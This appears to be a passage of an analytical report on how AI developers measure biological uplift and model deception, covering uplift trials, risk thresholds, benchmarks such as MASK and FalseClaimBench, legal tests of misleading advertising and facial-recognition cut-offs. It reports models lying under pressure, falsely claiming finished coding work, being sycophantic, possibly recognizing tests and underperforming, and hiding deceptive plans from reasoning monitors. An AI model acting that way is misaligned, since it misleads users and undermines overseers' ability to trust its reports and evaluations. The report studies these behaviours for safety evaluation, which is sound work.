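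The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them.

So few people finished that the trial could detect only a large effect. With five successes in the control group, the model group would have needed 13, a rate about two and a half times as high, to pass the researchers' significance test at the usual 5 percent level, so the trial would probably have missed a real doubling of the success rate.

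On other measures, people with models did modestly better. They had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

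### A computer-based study

A second study from February 2026 found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

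The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without models, in an order that the researchers fixed rather than randomized. This allowed each person's results to be compared with their own, but the sample was still small. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did the longer tasks, usually one each, under a single randomly assigned condition.

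The models gave no clear uplift on one set of problems, for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58 percent, and people with models scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search for literature, which left less for the models to add.

### One result, three effect sizes

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". A reader would expect that to turn 5 percent into about 21 percent, but their own figure is just over 17. The explanation is probably that 4.16 is an odds ratio, since the confidence interval that goes with it, 2.63 to 6.87, is labeled as one. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With accuracies of 5 and 17 percent, the odds ratio is

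(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9.

Rounding and statistical adjustment could explain the remaining gap. The same two accuracies also give a rise of 12 percentage points, or a 3.4-fold increase. The table compares these figures with two results from the laboratory trial.

| Outcome | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the computer-based study | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
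| Success in cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | about 14 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Completion of all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The differences in the first two rows both qualify if "meaningful" means at least ten percentage points, but only the first qualifies if it means at least a doubling. No company's wording specifies which measure to use.

The difference in percentage points shows how many more people out of every hundred would succeed, which is closest to what matters for a policy about harm. A ratio can look alarming when the change is tiny, such as a rise from one in a million to three in a million. But for a catastrophe, a small change in probability can matter a great deal, and a rule requiring a ten-point increase would ignore a rise from 1 to 9 percent. The odds ratio is convenient for statisticians but the least suitable for a policy, because readers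 tend to mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. For example, a rise from 50 to 80 percent has an odds ratio of 4, but the probability increases only 1.6-fold.

An evaluator should therefore report both success rates, and a policy should specify the measure as well as the cut-off. Even then, a gain of twelve correct answers per hundred exam questions does not mean that twelve more people per hundred could carry out the work in a laboratory.

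### Benchmark scores as proxies

Trials with people are slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, after companies had released newer models. Developers therefore rely heavily on benchmarks, which test the model alone and take far less time.

A model's benchmark score can overstate or understate how well people perform with its help. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. But people often fail to draw out a model's best performance. On a similar test in molecular biology, models working alone scored 49 percent, while novices using models scored 25 percent. On a general exam, however, the novices using models scored 28 percent, while the best model alone scored 21 percent.

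A low benchmark score may be more informative than a high one, since a model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to be much help with hard ones. Benchmarks can therefore help rule out danger, until models do well on all of them. Shanghai AI Lab reached this limit in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which used test results to place 18 models in green, yellow or red zones. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red for suspending development or release. The lab could not rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry, and said any firmer claim would require detailed study of how an attack might happen.

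Model scores on the virology test have kept rising. Anterola and colleagues report scores of about 35 percent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and about 52 percent for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, compared with 22 percent for experts. The two February studies used models from the start of that period, so their results provide little evidence of how much newer models can help a novice.

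### From a ratio to a judgment

Anthropic came close to using a numerical threshold in its own expert uplift trials, in which participants were scored on written laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group. Those using Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, scored 1.97 times as high, just under the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning signal. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor.

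The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. The trials were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the near miss and the later decline. Anterola and colleagues add that a model may recognize a test and underperform. The maximum score also limits the ratio. If the maximum is 100 and the control group averages 55, no model can double that average. A protocol that scores twice as many points is also not necessarily twice as likely to work.

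In October 2024, before it reported these ratios, Anthropic replaced the predefined tests in its policy with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. In its 2026 policy, the company says it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

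The wording of a threshold has also caused problems. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons referred to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company conceded in its April report on Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" gave significant help if those words were taken literally. It argued that a literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind. In May, it adopted the present test of whether a model can replace scarce specialists.

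The new wording is more precise, and a threshold that many models have already crossed without much consequence is probably a bad proxy for catastrophe. But a company that rewrites a threshold just as its models meet the old wording has a conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a weakening unless the company explains its changes. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, but the only explanation it gives there for this one is that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

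OpenAI kept its wording but required less evidence to act. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having crossed the biological threshold at release, even though OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5. In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly treated Claude Opus 4 as having provisionally crossed its lower threshold. OpenAI has since applied "cannot rule out" reasoning to its highest threshold for cyberattacks.

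This kind of precaution follows from the error-cost rule. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, a company should act once the probability of danger exceeds about 2 percent. Unnecessary filters can block legitimate biologists, though Anthropic's safeguards include exemptions for trusted users. Neither company has published the probability at which it would act, so outsiders can't check whether either one applies the same caution to each model.

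A precautionary approach also changes what evidence a company needs from a trial. In the laboratory trial, one group had five successes on the core tasks and the other had four. The confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.24 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect and 2 means a doubling. A company that adds safeguards only when uplift is proven would not add them on this result, because the interval includes 1, while a company that adds them unless it can rule out a doubling would do so, because the interval also includes 2.

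### Criteria for exceeding a threshold

Two proposals from July 2026 try to make these decisions more explicit. The first, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack a study must cover, and how large an effect has to be.

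The researchers tested the criteria on an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans but never carried out any part of them. One group planned without the model and then revised its plans with it, a second planned only without it, and a third used it from the start. This let the researchers measure help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one. Experts rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which ones had involved the model.

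A result counts as material uplift only if the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after correcting for testing many measures at once, and is at least 10 percent of the scale (ten percentage points for an estimated probability). Both conditions must hold for creating plans and for improving them.

Only the radiological domain met this test. After Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters, a repeat of the study found that it no longer exceeded the criteria. By contrast, all four domains met a separate criterion for expert-level instruction, which required experts to judge at least 10 percent of the sampled material to be as good as an expert's teaching; the figure for biology was 19 percent. A company that looked only at answer quality would therefore have flagged every domain.

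The two conditions complement each other in the same way as the four-fifths rule and significance tests. Requiring an effect in both comparisons makes false alarms even rarer but also misses more real effects. If each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time.

The ten-point minimum is the weakest part of the criterion. For biological plans written with the model, the lowest of the experts' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 percent. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the increase would have been too small to count as material uplift. Other measures, such as the accuracy of individual steps, could still have triggered the criterion, but the rule is least sensitive where success is rare and its consequences are worst. Gupta and colleagues do not derive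 the minimum from any estimate of harm, and they expect the cut-offs to need recalibration as models improve.

### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola and colleagues start from harm instead. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it, summed over all types of attack.

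Suppose people make 10 attempts a year at some attack, each with a 1 percent chance of success and 1,000 casualties if it succeeds. The expected harm is 100 casualties a year. If a model doubles the chance of success and also encourages two more attempts, the expected harm rises to 240. If the original chance were one in 100,000, the same changes would raise it from 0.1 to 0.24. The same uplift ratio can therefore correspond to very different increases in harm, and a trial that measures only the success rate misses any increase in the number of attempts.

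Anterola and colleagues also multiply the formula's result by a factor that depends on how a company releases the model. This factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

For cyberattacks, they had enough data to attempt a calculation. From an estimate of $500 billion a year in global damage, they calculated that public access to the most advanced models could add about $68 billion a year, before counting any help AI gives to defenders. They call the inputs illustrative. The $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that uncertainty alone means the added harm could be between about $14 billion and $136 billion. They use the calculation to support a simpler trigger, which would require stronger safeguards for any model that ever completed a particular 32-step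 simulated attack on a company network within a set budget. GPT-5.5 had done so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Only OpenAI's policy required a response, because Anthropic's had no cyber threshold.

### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues declined to set a number for biological weapons because none of the three quantities can be observed. Sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has data on how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

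Existing tests do not settle whether a model gives meaningful uplift. An attack requires several stages, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If three stages have chances of 50, 5 and 2 percent, the overall chance is 0.05 percent. A model that made the first stage certain would only double that figure, while one that raised the last stage from 2 to 10 percent would increase it fivefold. Models currently help most with stages that depend on information, which are also the stages that benchmarks mostly measure, but the main obstacles are still materials and practical skill.

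This is only partly reassuring. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is nearly 10 percent, so a calculation that includes only one route understates the danger. Anterola and colleagues also cite evidence that AI design tools and laboratory automation are reducing the practical obstacles.

They found no biological test that covers the whole process, that the wider field has validated, and that models have not already mastered. The virology test covers one stage, and models score close to the maximum on some of the older question sets. Anthropic's expert trials cover most of the process, but outsiders can't replicate them. In a 2024 trial, the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model, but it rated whole plans and did not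 estimate the chance of success at each stage.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe the trigger they would use if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. A company would have to act if an attacker's overall chance of success rose by more than a set ratio, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, and if most of the improvement came from the hardest stages. With a ratio of 2, the first condition would be met if there were at least a one in ten chance that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

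A rough calculation with the laboratory trial shows how demanding that would be. The trial's pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is about 2.1, and the chance of more than a doubling is about 13 percent. The trial would therefore be slightly above the cut-off, even though it found no significant difference in its main outcome. Its estimate could not activate the trigger by itself, because it describes a typical laboratory task and not a whole attack. Activating the trigger would require estimates for the hardest stages, which nobody has yet produced.

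## What gets counted when a benchmark scores deception?

AI companies test whether their models deceive people, and some publish the result as a percentage. That percentage depends on what the testers count as deception. A false statement, a lie and a misleading advertisement are different in law, and a benchmark may count only one of them.

### Fraud, misleading claims and lies

To commit fraud, a speaker must know that a statement is false or not care whether it is true. In the English case *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of a tram company told investors that it had the right to run steam trams. The company still needed official consent, which it largely failed to get, and it collapsed. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud because they honestly believed what they had written. American courts generally apply a similar rule and also require that the speaker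 intended the listener to rely on the statement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC need not show that anyone was misled. A seller's intent matters mainly because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. The agency restated the test in the Federal Register (2016).

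The FTC judges the overall impression an ad makes, so an ad with a false headline may be deceptive even if its fine print is accurate. The FTC ignores misreadings by a few foolish people, such as those who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an ad can be deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, even if most people understand it correctly. The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception gives no percentage for a significant minority.

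Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent and whether it must succeed. On the traditional account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause a belief that the deceiver knows to be false, so a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt at deception. Some philosophers also count accidents, such as passing on a wrong date in good faith. Deception doesn't need words. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs his bags so that onlookers will think he is leaving on a journey.

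A person can lie without trying to deceive anyone. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth. The student hopes only to avoid punishment, and the dean never punishes anyone who hasn't confessed.

An evaluator has to choose between examining what the speaker knew, whether the words were true, and what the listener came to believe.

### False statements

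The simplest method compares a model's output with the facts. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports two such tests. In the first, a grader looks for unsupported claims in single answers to factual questions. The rate was 0.98 percent for Grok 4.5, 1.14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The second, FalseClaimBench, compares what a coding agent says it has done with the final state of its files. A higher score means fewer false claims of finished work. Grok 4.5 scored 84 percent, GPT-5.5 65 percent and Opus 4.8 59 percent.

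These tests detect false statements, and those in FalseClaimBench are also material, since a programmer who believes a bug is fixed may release the software. But neither test establishes whether the model had reason to know better. The directors in *Derry v. Peek* would have failed a test of this kind, and a model could improve its score on factual questions just by learning more facts.

Tests of false statements also miss statements that are true but misleading. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception. All 50 tested for fabrication, and nine tested for omissions. Only three touched on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, and none made them its main subject. Omissions and misleading truths are hard to test for because the tester has to specify what the model should have said or judge what readers would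 infer. The FTC's test covers both, so a model could do well on most of these benchmarks while misleading people in ways the FTC would call deceptive.

### Statements that contradict a belief

The best-known test of lying is MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. The benchmark has 1,500 test cases, 1,000 of them public, each about a fact that the tester can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.

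The tester gives the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as an instruction to write promotional material for a client whom the truth would embarrass. The tester also asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and adds two related questions if the answer is a yes or no. A second language model identifies the position each answer takes. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and software compares that belief with the answer under pressure. A contradiction counts as a lie. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief don't count as lies, but the software includes them in the total when it calculates the share of lies.

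This separates honesty from accuracy, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is counted as inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but not more honest. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0 percent.

The lie rate can still make a model that knows very little look more honest than it is. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, lied in 13.1 percent of cases, about half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was explicitly honest in only 13.9 percent, and in the rest it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Among cases where a model lied or was explicitly honest, Llama lied 49 percent of the time and Claude 36 percent.

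The rate also depends on how many times each prompt is run. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a case if the model lied at least once, Claude's rate rose from 26.6 to 42.1 percent. The single-run rate better estimates how often a user who asks once will get a lie, while the ten-run rate better estimates how often a persistent user can get one.

MASK is closer to a test for fraud than a fact check is because it tests a form of knowledge, but it assumes intent. It uses situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody and counts a contradiction there as a lie. It leaves out omissions and doesn't test whether a reader would believe the statement or act on it.

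The benchmark's scoring was checked in two ways. On 150 examples, labels assigned by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4 percent of the time. GPT-4o was also asked about its earlier answers, this time without the pressure, and its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of cases. The second check is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had made an honest mistake and then reconsidered would give the same admission.

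### The objection that models have no beliefs

Some critics would reject this approach, since a program that predicts text may have no beliefs to contradict and no intentions. Ren and colleagues reply by defining belief functionally, as the answer a model gives without pressure, provided that it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when someone asks the way to the French capital. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often.

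Biologists and philosophers have long discussed deception in animals. Some female fireflies copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls such signals deceptive because they misinform the receiver to the sender's benefit, whatever the firefly thinks. Shi and colleagues also avoid the question of machine minds by defining deception as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs in the people who receive it.

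The functional reply is good enough for measuring whether a model's answers change under pressure, but much less convincing for showing intent, which a fraud case requires. The objection hardly affects a test like the FTC's, which concerns what the audience believes and can apply to an ad regardless of what its author thought.

A more practical problem is that a model's neutral answer may not be honest either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses logic puzzles with no instruction to lie. Each puzzle lists which invented people can contact which others, and the model must work out whether a message could get from one person to another through these contacts.

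Their "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that a model gets a long question wrong but a shorter question about the same chain right. Their "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes with accuracy on equally difficult questions whose correct answer is no. If a model gets 90 percent of the first kind right and 60 percent of the second, the score is

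log(0.90 / 0.60) ≈ 0.41.

A score of zero means no preference. The researchers also reverse the wording of each question so that a bias toward answering "yes" cancels out. Among 16 leading models, the two scores generally rose together as the puzzles got harder.

Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception, but they go too far in treating high values on both as strong evidence. A model might take a shortcut and assume that long chains have no missing links. It would then make mistakes in one direction on hard puzzles and get the easy ones right, so both scores would be high without any intent to deceive.

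### Behavior that changes with incentives

Another approach is to give a model a reason to deceive and observe what it does. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the Fascist team. They gave the model a fake record of the game that ended with the other players demanding to know its side. The model would probably lose if it told the truth. The rules banned lying, but nobody enforced the ban.

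All 38 models lied at least once, but the chance of that depends on the number of trials, which ranged from 2 to 30 per model. A model that lies 10 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of doing so at least once in 30 trials, but only a 19 percent chance in two. The researchers also changed the team names and shortened the record, but lying still helped the model win. To show that the incentive caused the lies, they would need a version in which honesty was just as likely to win.

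Tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, come closer to a controlled comparison because they change only what the user seems to believe. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports two such tests. When users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, Grok 4.20 changed its answer 4 percent of the time. In the other test, xAI made two versions of each real user question by adding opposite opinions, such as that aliens are or aren't real. The model's responses differed substantially in 35 percent of pairs.

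Incentive tests provide evidence of motive, which can support a finding of intent, but they don't show that anyone was likely to be misled. People playing a bluffing game expect their opponents to lie, so even a deliberately false answer in the game might not count as deceptive under the FTC's test.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can search it for a plan to mislead. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a deception rate of 2.1 percent for GPT-5's reasoning responses in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, down from 4.8 percent for its earlier model o3. A written plan is the closest thing to a confession, so it is the best available evidence of both knowledge and purpose. But this method misses any plan that the model doesn't write down. xAI gives a similar warning about Grok 4.20, which mentioned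 that it was in a test in 9 percent of audit scenarios but may have recognized other tests without saying so.

Researchers can also look inside a model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of "features". Another model usually labels each one with the concept it seems to represent. If a feature labeled "deception" became active whenever the model lied, a tester could count lies directly.

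DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies in their game, while a feature about secrecy was reliably active. Turning down deception features didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its team, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

Internal measurements worked better on 149 prompts about insider trading, where unlabeled patterns of activity separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the features that best separated the two groups concerned subjects such as securities regulation and trade execution. They may have detected that a model was about to trade rather than that it was about to deceive someone. For now, internal measurements are too unreliable to supply the missing evidence of intent.

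### Ten transcripts and four deception rates

The table applies four definitions of deception to ten invented conversations in which a store's AI assistant sells headphones. The numbers are illustrative. "False" means the statement was untrue. "Lie" means it contradicted the model's answer to a neutral question. "Plan" means the written reasoning showed an aim to mislead the customer. "Misleading" means the conversation would probably mislead many reasonable customers about something that matters to them.

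| What the assistant did | False | Lie | Plan | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised 20 hours of battery life to win the sale, knowing it was 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Called the headphones waterproof, against its neutral answer, with no written reason | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gave the wrong warranty period by mistake | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Said that a laboratory had tested them, and deliberately left out that they failed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
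| Gave the correct price but forgot a compulsory monthly fee | No | No | No | Yes |
| Got the year of the company's founding wrong | Yes | No | No | No |
| Told a child, in a requested story, that elves made them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claimed a feature it believed they lacked, to win the sale, but they had it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Said that no rival had a higher rating, when all had the same rating | No | No | No | Yes |
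| Answered accurately and completely | No | No | No | No |
| **Deception rate** | **50%** | **40%** | **30%** | **60%** |

Only the first conversation counts under all four definitions. The first two columns give similar rates, but only three conversations count in both. A company that trained its assistant to stop making false statements could bring the first rate to zero and still have three conversations that count as misleading in the last column.

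Scoring fraud would require combining columns. The battery promise has the falsity, knowledge and purpose that a court would look for, and the half-truth about the laboratory might also qualify. The claim about the feature would not qualify, because it turned out to be true.

### Consumer surveys in court

American courts have decades of experience measuring whether a claim misleads people, mostly in lawsuits between competitors under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. If an ad is literally false, a court can stop it without evidence of how consumers understood it. In *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982), a Tropicana commercial showed an athlete squeezing an orange and pouring the juice straight into a carton. The federal appeals court in New York found this plainly false because Tropicana heated its juice before packing it.

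A company that sues over a true but misleading ad usually needs evidence of what consumers understood, and often pays for a survey. In two disputes over stomach medicines, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled on whether enough respondents had been misled. In 1994 it found that 7.5 percent were too few to support a claim against the makers of Maalox. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), it accepted 15 percent as a substantial share in a case over Mylanta "Night Time Strength".

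Another appeals court gave a similar figure in *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), an FTC case about ads for "the Safe Tire". The court said a finding of deception would be hard to overturn if an ad misled 15 percent, or even 10 percent, of the buying public. The FTC can often work out an implied claim by reading the ad. When it can't, it accepts surveys, expert opinion and consumer testimony.

A raw survey percentage is usually too high because some people guess or already held the false belief. Researchers therefore show a control group the same ad without the disputed claim and subtract that group's percentage from the raw one. Suppose 28 percent of people who see an ad say the product prevents colds, and 13 percent of the control group say so too. The net figure is 15 percent, like the one that succeeded in 2002. If the control figure were 21 percent, the net would be 7 percent, slightly below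 the one that failed in 1994. Courts often give little weight to a survey without a good control.

MASK's neutral questions control for what the model believes, but not for the grader's errors. A tester could measure those errors by removing the reason to lie from the same scenarios and counting how many "lies" the grader still reports. As in memorization tests, these false positives matter most when the reported rate of lying is very low.

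### Deception rates in system cards

xAI put a cut-off on MASK in August 2025. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) said that it would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2". The framework gives no reason for choosing 50 percent.

Models soon scored on both sides of the cut-off. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a rate of 47 percent for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning and 63 percent without. xAI also released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent, explaining that it was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the cut-off had no exception for either reason.

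The same post argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning the danger that a powerful model pursues harmful goals of its own. This objection has some merit, because a model could conceal such goals by staying silent, and MASK doesn't count omissions. But lying to users is harmful in itself, and MASK is a reasonable test of one form of it.

The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June names no benchmark or cut-off in its section on loss of control. The final decision on whether a risk is acceptable rests on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. xAI still publishes MASK results, including in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), but under changed rules.

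| Model | Date of system card | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | April 2026, for comparison | Modified MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The deception rate fell about fortyfold between April and July, but the test also changed. MASK-Rectified no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The Grok 4.5 card reports no score under the older rule, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from changes in the model and how much from the change in grading.

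The story about elves shows a good reason to exclude role-play. But the new rule depends on what the model understands, while the FTC's test depends on the audience. If a model playing a company spokesperson writes a false press release, the model may treat this as role-play, but readers won't know that it is. Some of MASK's test cases involve an outside audience like this, so a grader could clear a model of lying even though the text would mislead the public.

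The increase from 0.67 to 1.90 percent is also hard to interpret. On a test with 1,000 questions, it would mean about 12 more answers counted as lies, which a small grading error could produce. xAI corrected the MASK results in the Grok 4.6 card five days after publishing it. The earlier fall from 43 to 27 percent may not reflect honesty alone, since xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 had become better at following instructions.

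How honest a model looks also depends on which test a reader picks from the card. Grok 4.5's rate of 0.67 percent suggests that it almost never lies. Its score of 84 percent on FalseClaimBench suggests that about one report in six claimed work the agent had not done, if the score roughly corresponds to the share of honest reports.

xAI's old limit of 50 percent looks very lenient beside the 15 percent that courts have accepted as proof of a misleading ad, but the two figures have different denominators. A consumer survey counts the people whom one claim misled. MASK counts the prompts on which a model lied, and everyone who reads one of those lies might believe it.

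To compare the two, an evaluator would need to know how often users put a model under pressure and how often they believe the result. Suppose that 2 percent of conversations give the model a reason to lie, it lies in 27 percent of those, and half of the users believe it. The model then misleads people in 0.27 percent of conversations, or 2.7 million out of every billion. That rate is far below 15 percent, but an advertiser can't defend a misleading claim by averaging it with its honest ones. A court would ask how many of the people the model told about a particular product were misled.

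## How far can the choice of threshold change the headline?

When xAI published a much lower dishonesty rate for its newer models, it had also changed what counted as a lie. Even with the same data and grading, an evaluator can make the headline result look good or bad by changing the cut-off on a score, the success rate a model has to reach, the denominator, or the method of combining repeated trials.

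### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a grader scores 100 answers from each of two chatbots for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 100. Chatbot A gives 20 answers that score above 50, and 10 of them score above 90. Chatbot B gives 40 answers above 50, but only 2 above 90. B looks twice as harmful as A if the threshold is 50, but A looks five times as harmful as B if it is 90.

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default threshold of 80 percent, the software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

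Amazon replied that an 80 percent threshold was suitable for photographs of things like chairs, and that police should use 99 percent. It ran its own test at 99 percent, with a collection of faces more than 30 times as large, and reported no false matches. These percentages are similarity scores, so a match at 80 percent does not mean an 80 percent chance that both photographs show the same person.

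Amazon's reply showed that users could avoid these errors, but not that police did. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it set no threshold. A higher threshold also misses more genuine matches, and a count of false matches doesn't include those misses.

### Changing the denominator

The ACLU's 28 false matches are 5.2 percent of the 535 members of Congress. But the software checked each member against 25,000 photographs, so the false matches are about 0.0002 percent of its roughly 13.4 million comparisons. A headline could report either that the software wrongly linked one member in 19 to an arrest or that it was right 99.9998 percent of the time.

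The first figure is more useful to someone whose face the police search for, because a single search involves thousands of comparisons. The denominator also affects the figures on race. About 39 percent of the false matches were people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress, so about 10 percent of the members of color were falsely matched, compared with 4 percent of the others. OpenAI's regurgitation rates varied similarly with the denominator.

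### British police settings

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's official measurement institute, published test results for the facial recognition software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used on live video. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognized 89 percent of the people on a watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

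At the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the software wrongly matched significantly more black people than white or Asian people. At 0.60 the difference was not statistically significant, and at 0.64 there were no false matches. The Metropolitan Police cited the study as evidence that the system was unbiased at the thresholds it used. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who had reviewed the force's early trials, objected that the test had produced too few false matches at those thresholds to support the claim. His objection is sound, because a high threshold can make a difference between groups disappear by leaving almost no errors to compare.

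A later dispute concerned searches of the national police database, where officers look for a suspect's face among stored custody photographs. The laboratory published its results in December 2025. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for black people. For black women it was 9.9 percent.

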